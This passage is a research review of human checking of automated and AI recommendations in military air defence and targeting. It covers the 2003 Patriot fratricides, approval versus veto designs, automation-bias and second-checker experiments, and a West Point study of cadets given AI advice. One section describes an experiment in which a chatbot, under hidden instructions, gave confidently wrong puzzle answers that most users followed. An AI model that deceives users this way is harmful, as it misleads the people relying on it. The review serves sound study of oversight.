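An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. The short flight time left little opportunity to abort, which supports him at least on that point. In December 2004 Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although it had also found that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status.

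The improvised safeguard failed because bringing the launchers to "ready" also removed the last barrier to firing. The director understood "ready" to mean only preparing the weapon. A separate command for consent to fire would have let him prepare the launchers while he continued to look at the track.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

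The board also identified several shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share information well enough, which could leave a battery almost alone on the battlefield. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

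Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate and wanted to know how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to design. Developers had automated much of the work and left operators to handle whatever the software could not, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. Exercises rewarded crews for performing set drills correctly, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias.

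Hawley had predicted such accidents in 1992, so he had a personal reason to see the 2003 accidents as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, and the Army's own board criticised the training.

The benefit of better training is disputed. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators probably could not have reduced the danger much, because the IFF problems left them with very little time and information to override a classification. It mostly blames a development process that consulted users too late. This explains well why the software was unreliable, but the two accidents suggest that training still mattered, even without new software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed only to know that descending aircraft could resemble anti-radiation missiles and that waiting might resolve the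 doubt. In the other accident, the tactical director needed to know what an order to make the launchers ready would do.

### What the Army changed

The first change came during the war, after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. They could then engage only with specific authorisation from an Air Force controller. Hawley writes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, because there was too little time to get permission, and that it effectively removed Patriot from the fight. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was never tested against one. The Air Force still held engagement authority over Patriot when he wrote in 2017.

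The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as having the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Operators could now withhold consent through this control instead of the launcher setting that had misled the tactical director. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and added training scenarios based on the 2003 accidents. Instructors began teaching crews to question the system and check its classifications.

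These changes did less to improve the crews' expertise. The Army did not lengthen training substantially, and its personnel system still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around repeated practice on difficult cases, but the Army bought only some of the equipment and largely ignored the teaching method. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that a later version of Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided. During tests of software upgrades, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

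The British Ministry of Defence had also begun to carry out recommendations that aircraft check their IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

### Approval and veto in experiments

Approval before action and veto during action look very similar in theory. They are levels five and six on a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces.

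*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared the two designs directly. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, approval (management by consent) and veto (management by exception). One group's decision aid was always correct, and the other's was correct 95% of the time. The researchers told neither group how reliable its aid was. Approval had clear performance advantages over manual control and veto. Participants' ratings of workload, awareness and trust varied with the number of drones and the reliability of the aid.

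This finding supports human approval when there is time for it. But the study had only twelve participants, and searching for targets with drones is much less demanding than stopping a ballistic missile.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many missiles one person can supervise. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles alongside other tasks. Performance and awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer badly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

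The Tomahawk experiment measured workload and did not test approval against veto, but it suggests a weakness of approval. If a proper check takes ten seconds, an operator who is busy 70% of the time can make about four checks a minute. A fifth missile in that minute would have to wait, or the operator would have to approve the engagement after a shorter check. Under veto, the system would engage the fifth missile even if the operator had not checked it.

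More recently, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The ship's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those that Yemen's Houthi forces were firing at the ship's group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators concluded that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it, Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported. Requiring the captain's approval adds little in such circumstances, because he would be checking the target against the same mistaken picture as his team.

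A minimum decision time does not solve this problem either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but it lacked a link to the wider air picture and a reason to doubt the symbol on its screen.

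### When checking costs lives

Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he also makes a strong case for automatic modes. When many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on controlling each engagement may be overwhelmed. He also warns that supervisors may trust the automation too little and restrict it more than the situation warrants, a problem similar to algorithm aversion.

Missing a missile can be deadly. In 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a timing error in the software, but a human check that took too long would have had the same result.

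The reviewer formula from earlier in the report can include these unequal harms. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Suppose a reviewer had a 50% chance of stopping each wrongful engagement. With three lives at stake, he would have saved 1.5 on average. Suppose also that each ballistic missile that got through had a one-in-ten chance of killing 28 people, an average of 2.8 deaths. The reviewer would then have caused more deaths than he prevented, on average, if he had more than about a 6% chance of blocking each of the nine justified engagements.

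These probabilities are invented, and a war with fewer missiles or more crowded skies would give a different threshold. The calculation also leaves out the wider effects of distrust. Pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries in 2003, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a battery he believed had targeted him, damaging its radar. Still, the example shows that a check that takes longer than the time available for an intercept blocks every justified engagement, however good the reviewer's judgement.

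The choice between approval and veto therefore depends on the kind of target and how many arrive at once. The division below is a judgement based on these cases and calculations.

| Situation | Time for a person to decide | Error to fear most | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many ballistic missiles at once | Seconds for each | Letting one through | Veto during action, for as long as the attack lasts |
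| One apparent ballistic missile among many friendly flights | Very little | Either error can kill | Approval if other sensors can confirm the track in time, otherwise veto |
| Apparent anti-radiation missile, from an enemy with few of them | About a minute in the Tornado case | Shooting down a friendly aircraft | Approval, after waiting to see whether the track changes |
| Ground target proposed by a decision-support system | Usually minutes or longer | Killing the wrong people | Approval, with time to refer doubts upwards |

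The F/A-18 case shows a weakness in sorting targets this way. The batteries were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, and the false track put a friendly jet in that category. Reserving the fastest response for the most dangerous targets depends on the software labelling targets correctly. The Defense Science Board recommended protection that did not depend on the label, including safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air-defence systems. Such measures can provide evidence before the last minute, while someone still has time to use it.

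## Experiments with crews and second checkers

A second person can check a machine's advice in case the first trusts it too much. In psychology experiments, this usually helped much less than one would expect from doubling the number of people checking. Most of the experiments tested students, and some tested professional pilots.

### Student crews with an imperfect aid

*Automation* describes experiments that Skitka's group ran in a research programme with NASA. In one, 80 undergraduates each worked alone at a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map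 were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the screen. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The aid alone was right on 88, so having students review its advice barely changed the overall error rate.

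The next experiment added a second person. Skitka had reasons to expect that this could either improve or worsen performance. People often work harder around others, but they also tend to try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In one earlier study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

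She recruited 144 students; 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Across crews of one and two, the average crew missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

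"Equally likely" is slightly stronger than the data justify. Scores varied so widely from crew to crew that an experiment with 48 crews of each size could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error per crew. It probably would have detected the benefit expected from two independent checkers. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each miss 31% independently, both will miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six.

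The experiment also allowed the co-pilot to speak up but not to overrule the pilot, because only the pilot could press the buttons. The error counts therefore do not show whether the co-pilot noticed nothing, noticed something and kept quiet, or spoke up and was ignored.

Skitka tried other remedies at the same time. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. Students told that they *could* check the aid followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average, and those told that they *must* check it followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third group also learned about automation bias and the two errors it causes, and followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid stayed silent, since they then had nothing to check.

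In 2001, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues published a companion study of professional pilots in a NASA simulator. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews. The study had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it shows that trained two-person crews make these errors, but not how many the second pilot prevents.

### Less checking when someone else checks

The American experiments counted errors. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin also counted how often people checked the automation, which gives a better idea of why a second person adds so little.

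Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, gave participants several tasks, including monitoring an automated process. One group worked alone. The researchers told a second group that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel. A third group was told the same thing but also expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. People who expected a crewmate but no feedback checked the automation significantly less than the other two groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

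In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey found a similar effect with 36 participants doing tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. Participants with a crewmate cross-checked less than those working alone, and the two crewmates together did no better than one person alone.

In two further experiments reported in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the team did not outperform a single person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team outperformed a single person.

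A simple calculation shows how a small loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If each checker independently catches a share d of the errors, two together catch 1 − (1−d)². The numbers below are illustrative.

| Reviewers | Share of errors each one catches | Share they catch together |
|---|---|---|
| One, attentive | 50% | 50% |
| Two, both attentive | 50% | 75% |
| Two, each relying partly on the other | 30% | 51% |
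| Two, each relying more on the other | 25% | 44% |
| Three, each relying on the other two | 20% | 49% |

If two reviewers relax so that each catches 30% of errors instead of 50%, together they catch hardly more than one attentive reviewer working alone, and the unit pays for two people. If each catches less than about 29%, the unit would catch more errors with a single reviewer who knows that nobody else is checking.

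The loss in Cymek's experiments was smaller than in this example. If a person working alone finds half the failures, someone who finds 25% fewer catches 37.5%, and two such people working independently should still catch 61% between them. For a team to do no better than one person working alone, that person must have found nearly nine failures in ten, or the partners must have tended to miss the same ones. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

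If partners miss the same failures, a second checker is less useful to targeting staffs. Two analysts who look at the same drone footage with the same "rocket launcher" label can make the same mistake for the same reasons, even if both work hard. The matching reports from two Patriot batteries in 2003 may have been an error of this kind. Giving the second analyst data from a different sensor might prevent such errors, as might hiding the software's label until they have formed their own opinion, but telling analysts to concentrate would not.

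In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues later looked for social loafing in people who worked alongside a robot. They told participants they were in a team with the robot and showed them its work, but the participants never worked directly with it. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* quotes one of the researchers as saying the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in longer shifts, when the work is routine and people get little feedback. Cymek named the laboratory setting as the main limitation and wanted to repeat the work with skilled workers in real workplaces. People in a laboratory know someone is watching them, so these experiments may understate the problem.

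### Making each checker answerable

Individual feedback worked in Berlin, which suggests that people check properly when they expect to answer for their own work. The evidence from pilots is less clear.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making some pilots more accountable than others did not significantly change how well they performed. But the researchers found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

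That second result is a correlation. Pilots may feel more accountable because they are careful, in which case ordering them to feel accountable would do nothing. Professional pilots may also already assume that they will have to answer for mistakes, so an experimenter's reminder adds little. Such a reminder is more useful for students. Consistent with this, students in Skitka's first experiment who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

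Other research is more favourable. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines instead of with each other.

The Berlin feedback was more specific than a general demand for accountability because it concerned how well each person monitored the process. A commander who tells his staff they are all responsible for a strike gives no individual much reason to reopen the footage, but a record of who opened it, and for how long, might give them one. The system has to make this record at the time, because people's memories of their own checking are unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared, much as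 some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descending aircraft.

### Training people to speak up

An officer on the Vincennes noticed that the aircraft might be an airliner and said so, so more attentive checkers would not have solved the problem. Airlines have tried to address this kind of failure through crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that it began as a response to accidents in which the crew was found at fault and that it includes making sure pilots draw on their teammates' opinions. Airlines later extended it to cabin crew and ground staff, and other fields adopted it, most notably medicine.

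One technique is the graded challenge, in which a junior member objects more firmly each time he gets no adequate answer. In the truck case from the start of the report, an analyst might begin by asking whether anyone has confirmed the launcher. If the commander dismisses the question, the analyst says that the footage shows irrigation pipes, then asks for a delay to check with a second sensor, and finally calls a halt. The steps matter because people tend to phrase objections to a superior as hints, which a busy superior can miss. The officer on the Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" had taken a first step but had no agreed next step to follow it.

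Some crews also have a rule that lets any member stop an action. At many airlines, either pilot can call for a go-around, and the pilot at the controls must then abandon the landing without arguing. The rule works partly because a mistaken call does little harm, since the aircraft burns some extra fuel and tries again. Halting a strike on a parked truck by mistake may do about as little harm if the sensors can keep watching the truck, but halting a missile interception by mistake may lead to deaths, and the crew can't try again.

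The evidence that such training prevents accidents is weaker than the training's popularity suggests. Johnson's lecture slides, *Human Error and Group Work*, cite research in which the captains of more effective crews voiced more plans and asked for more information before deciding. But those captains may have communicated more because they were already good at their jobs, and the slides do not show whether teaching communication skills would improve other crews. Accident rates do not resolve the question either, because accidents are rare and airlines changed their aircraft, navigation aids and procedures over the same decades.

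The go-around rule and the graded challenge are therefore sensible practices with a plausible mechanism, and they probably have some effect. But good evidence would require an experiment in which some junior crew members learn to challenge a machine's recommendation and others do not, and researchers then count correct objections, mistaken objections and changed decisions. Skitka's training result comes closest, but it concerned what students did when the aid gave bad advice, not whether anyone listened to them.

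### From student pairs to military staffs

Most participants in the American pair experiment had little at stake. They were students of similar standing who received course credit, and no pilot could damage a co-pilot's career. On a targeting staff, the second checker may be a captain reviewing a major's work, or a contractor who wants his contract renewed. None of the experiments above varied rank, so any claim about how rank affects the checking of AI recommendations is an inference.

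The main source for that inference is testimony from inside the armed forces. Barno and Bensahel (2019) argue in *Loyalty and Dissent* that orders travel down the American chain of command far better than unwelcome news travels up. Barno is a retired lieutenant general. The article is mainly about generals and admirals, who are under pressure not to speak freely despite their seniority. New generals are told to be team players and stay in their lane, and their superiors can take even private disagreement as disloyalty. Promotion to the top two ranks depends largely on the opinions of a few very senior officers, so criticising one of them is risky for an officer's career.

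In one of Barno and Bensahel's examples, field commanders during the war in Afghanistan asked for commercial mapping software that could help predict enemy activity and reduce casualties from roadside bombs. They say Army generals in the Pentagon repeatedly turned the commanders down to protect the Army's own intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System. The Army ignored many complaints about the system's performance, and reports that criticised the programme were destroyed. Users had noticed the software's faults and reported them through the chain of command, but people further up with a budget to defend stood in the way.

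Their other main example is a pair of collisions in 2017 that killed 17 American sailors. Admirals throughout the surface fleet knew that crews were overworked and undertrained. Some complained, but apparently none felt strongly enough to threaten resignation.

These cases show that rank and career concerns can suppress or deflect an objection. They cannot show how often this happens, because Barno and Bensahel chose cases that ended badly, and objections that generals accept rarely get written about. The cases also don't involve decisions made in minutes. An officer who keeps quiet for years about training standards may still object immediately when he sees children in a drone feed.

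Military staffs could also be better checkers than students because they train for longer, their mistakes can kill people, and they may face an investigation afterwards. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a thesis on Apache attack helicopters, argues that having two pilots gives the crew a kind of "social redundancy" when enemy troops are hard to recognise. The argument is reasonable for a crew who know each other well and sit in the same aircraft. It applies less well to a lawyer and an analyst who work in different buildings and have never met, although those two are less likely to overlook the same things.

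The experiments support the claim that, in laboratory tasks, people often check less when they share the job. The same thing probably happens on a targeting staff that handles many similar recommendations in a shift, though no one has measured it. Rank probably also keeps people from reporting some of the errors they do notice.

### Changing the institution as well as the checker

Recent proposals go beyond training individuals, which is not enough on its own. For example, staff who have been taught to check a system's output may stop doing so if their organisation rewards speed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* makes recommendations for addressing automation bias at three levels: the user, the design of the technology and the organisation.

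Britain has gone further than most countries in formally assigning people to challenge plans. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink in government, the Ministry of Defence issued a handbook in 2018 that says anyone may challenge a plan and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses outside experts, wargames and red teams (groups assigned to argue against a plan). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has recommended short expert briefings just before high-stakes national security decisions that depend on AI.

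Barno and Bensahel propose structured debates, red teams of generals and admirals, and confidential dissent channels through which service members could send criticism to senior leaders. The State Department has a dissent channel, but the American military had none when they wrote. Such a channel might have helped the officers who complained about the Army's intelligence system. It would be too slow to resolve doubts about a target that will drive away in ten minutes, but it could be used to report that the software keeps mislabelling farm vehicles.

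Official challengers can also be wrong. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans offered an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. Its defenders called this healthy criticism, but Senator Carl Levin later accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the policy the administration already wanted. A red team's place in the organisation matters for a similar reason. A decision-maker can ignore a team that is too far from him, and a team that depends on him for promotion may learn to argue only against plans he already dislikes.

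Software could also do the challenging. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, has a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on analysts' draft reports, suggests overlooked evidence and points out weak reasoning. The software will not get bored, but analysts may put less effort into a draft if they expect a machine to catch its faults. *Lean back or lean in?* set out to explore this possibility using a robot.

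The remedies for inattention and for fear of objecting partly conflict. The Berlin experiments improved checking by tracking what each person did, whereas a dissent channel protects people by keeping their names from those they criticise. An officer has good reason to stay quiet if his unit logs every objection under his name and a promotion board can read the log. But he also has good reason to skip checks if nobody can see who did them.

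A unit could track whether each checker examined the evidence while restricting who can see what the checker concluded. Feedback requires cases with known answers, which real strikes often do not provide. Airport security services create such cases by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A targeting unit could do the same with recorded footage in exercises, but planting false targets in a live system would be reckless because some checkers would approve them. The feedback should cover both the errors a checker missed and the correct recommendations he rejected. Otherwise, he could improve his record by objecting to everything.

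## The West Point experiment on AI advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft with help from an adviser that was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets appeared to reject good advice just as often as the public did, but that result is much less certain than it looks.

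### Ten aircraft and an adviser

Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether they were friendly or hostile, using a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The cadets first did five practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds, and part of the aircraft was hard to see. In the harder five of these rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

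After the cadet gave a first answer, a supposed team member recommended "friendly" or "enemy". The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether its advice was right. The cadet then saw the first answer again and could keep or change it. In one of the nine conditions, the cadet received no advice and the first answer was final.

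For comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 people from a 2022 survey that had used the same task in nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets paid attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Neither description had a clear effect on the 702 members of the public. (The paper's text puts the overall rate of switching at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its tables give 14% and 23%, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

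### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones nobody could have checked the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Coded as following wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

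The 3.9% is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. The last row is a better estimate of the chance that a participant followed wrong advice, because it comes from a regression on wrong-advice rounds alone. Its margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, but they do not overlap.

The denominators also appear too large. According to the paper, the table counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are close to the expected number of rounds with AI advice of any kind. For 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, that number is about 524, and the table's total is 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the table's total is 1,592. Random advice on a two-way choice should contradict the first answer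 only about half the time, so there should be roughly half as many contradicting rounds.

If the table does cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, the finding on over-reliance still holds. About half the advice was wrong, which means roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice for the cadets and 796 for the public. The cadets followed the wrong advice in 20 of those rounds (8%) and the public in 143 (18%). Both rates are consistent with the regression.

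The finding on algorithm aversion is more doubtful. The cadets' 229 "rejections" would make up 89% of the 258 or so rounds with correct advice. Cadets probably did not reject correct advice that often. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed with him, so he had nothing to reject. The public's 45.1% would have the same fault. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less averse than the public and concluded that they were not, but these counts cannot support either the prediction or the conclusion.

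### Would the cadets' overrides have helped?

The paper does not calculate whether the cadets' overrides would have improved on the AI's own answers, but a rough estimate is possible. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, about 199 of the AI's 258 correct recommendations matched the cadet's first answer, and the other 59 corrected a mistake. The cadets accepted 29 of those corrections and kept their own wrong answer 30 times. Of the AI's 258 wrong recommendations, about 199 contradicted a correct first answer, and the cadets switched to the AI's answer in 20 of those cases.

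On these estimates, the cadets accepted about half of the useful corrections and a tenth of the harmful ones. In the reviewer formula, that means catching about 69% of the AI's errors and spoiling about 12% of its correct outputs. Letting the cadets overrule the AI would therefore improve accuracy if the AI was wrong more than about 15% of the time. Their review would raise accuracy from 70% to about 82% for a weaker AI, but lower it from 95% to about 87% for a stronger one.

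The same calculation gives a much worse result for the public. They got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. At that accuracy, their overrides would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than half the time.

These results depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the first answers. The practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features, so the cadets may have done worse afterwards. If their first answers were right only 65% of the time, the AI would have to be wrong about 29% of the time before their overrides helped. Cadets might also treat a better AI differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

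The error rate the experimenters chose also favored cadets who were reluctant to change their answers. The advice was right half the time on a two-way choice, so it contained no information and the best policy was to ignore it. The cadets did not know this, because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. With a reliable targeting system, the same reluctance would cause more errors from rejecting good advice.

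### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both of the survey's quiz questions correctly, compared with fewer than 0.3% of all respondents in the nine-country survey. The cadets were both more excited about AI and more wary of it than the public. The public leaned toward agreeing that AI is generally more accurate than people, but more cadets disagreed than agreed.

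The idea that knowing about AI protects people from trusting it too much comes from the earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. The predicted chance of switching to an AI's answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most.

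The curve has the expected shape, but it measures how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who switched may have been correcting a mistake. The rise from 20% to 25% could therefore reflect more automation bias, less algorithm aversion or some of each. A separate analysis, which comes closer to measuring judgement, found that among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

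The West Point data support the knowledge theory less than one would expect. In the regression on wrong advice, participants' background in AI and their trust in it made no significant difference after controlling for whether they were cadets. Neither did practice scores, age or sex. The cadets differed from the other participants in some way that the questionnaire did not capture, which may have been their military training, the academy's selection of applicants, or the effort they put in. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director had emailed, and they earned a tiny amount of course credit.

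Another possible explanation is that attitudes to AI changed between the surveys. Chatbots became common between 2022 and 2025, and many people saw one give a wrong answer confidently. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. Their reply is plausible for people's ability to recognise a wing tip, but less so for their willingness to believe a machine. Testing civilian students in 2025, or the same cadets before and after their AI courses, would have separated these explanations.

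Even if training were proven to affect the cadets' decisions, that would be limited evidence about how a targeting staff would behave. The cadets changed their own answers in private, without consequences and with no superior involved, and the picture did not change. The researchers could not measure errors of omission because the cadets could reconsider only after receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, officers later in their careers, and teams.

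### Faulty advice and a 30-second limit

All participants in the West Point experiment worked under a time limit, so it cannot show how the limit affected them. Shaw and Nave varied the time available in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), although they used reasoning puzzles instead of aircraft. The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants could ask an AI chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and, with equal confidence, the obvious wrong answer to others.

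In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, even though roughly half its answers were wrong.

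The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its faulty advice 72% of the time under the limit and 75% of the time without it, so the limit did not make them noticeably more likely to follow bad advice. It did reduce accuracy on the puzzles, from 52% to 39% across all the questions on which the chatbot was available.

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments suggests that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their term for uncritically adopting an AI's answer. The analysis compared people who followed faulty advice with people who rejected it and then answered correctly. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect on the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly tenfold. The analysis also shows that fewer rejections succeeded under the time limit. People rejected the faulty answer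 and found the right one in only about 6% of cases, while in about 14% they rejected it and gave a different wrong answer.

How much this matters for a military override depends on whether the officer must then choose an alternative. Refusing a mistaken strike prevents the harm even if the officer has no idea what the targeted building is. But if he rejects a recommended convoy route, he has to choose another, and under pressure his choice may be no better.

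Participants in these experiments followed bad advice 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about 8% at West Point. Much of the gap comes from the method. The puzzles were designed to mislead, people could choose when to consult the chatbot and presumably did so when they were stuck, and at West Point only a change of answer counted as following advice. Cadets also had to commit to an answer before receiving any advice, whereas chatbot users could ask for it before thinking at all. If this difference in order explains even part of the gap, it strengthens the case for hiding the software's label until analysts have formed their own opinion, though they might then cling to their first answers when the software was right.

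In the third experiment, payments and feedback reduced both errors. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, which was still less than half but up from 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, at 92% compared with 88%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all advice. Shaw and Nave always combined the payments with the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

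### The right to modify

Being allowed to change a machine's output may also affect whether people use the machine at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts and let them choose whether to rely on an imperfect algorithm. People were more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Letting them adjust more made little further difference.

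Allowing small changes to a system's recommendations is useful for an armed force whose officers distrust good software. A commander who can reorder a list of targets or change the time of an attack may accept a system that he would otherwise ignore, and small changes will do little damage to good recommendations. A tight limit on changes would also have contained the cadets' worst overrides, in which they rejected correct advice and kept a wrong answer.

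The same limit would stop the commander from correcting a serious error. Adjusting a forecast by a few points makes sense because a forecast can be slightly wrong, but if the software has mislabelled a truck as a rocket launcher, the commander needs the power to reject the target. Choosing the weapon or timing does not help. A little control could also reassure the commander more than it should. It makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm, so it could make them more willing to use a bad one. An armed force could test this by giving officers the same power to modify a good system and a poor one, and measuring whether they still prefer the good one.

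### Advice that a commander cannot check

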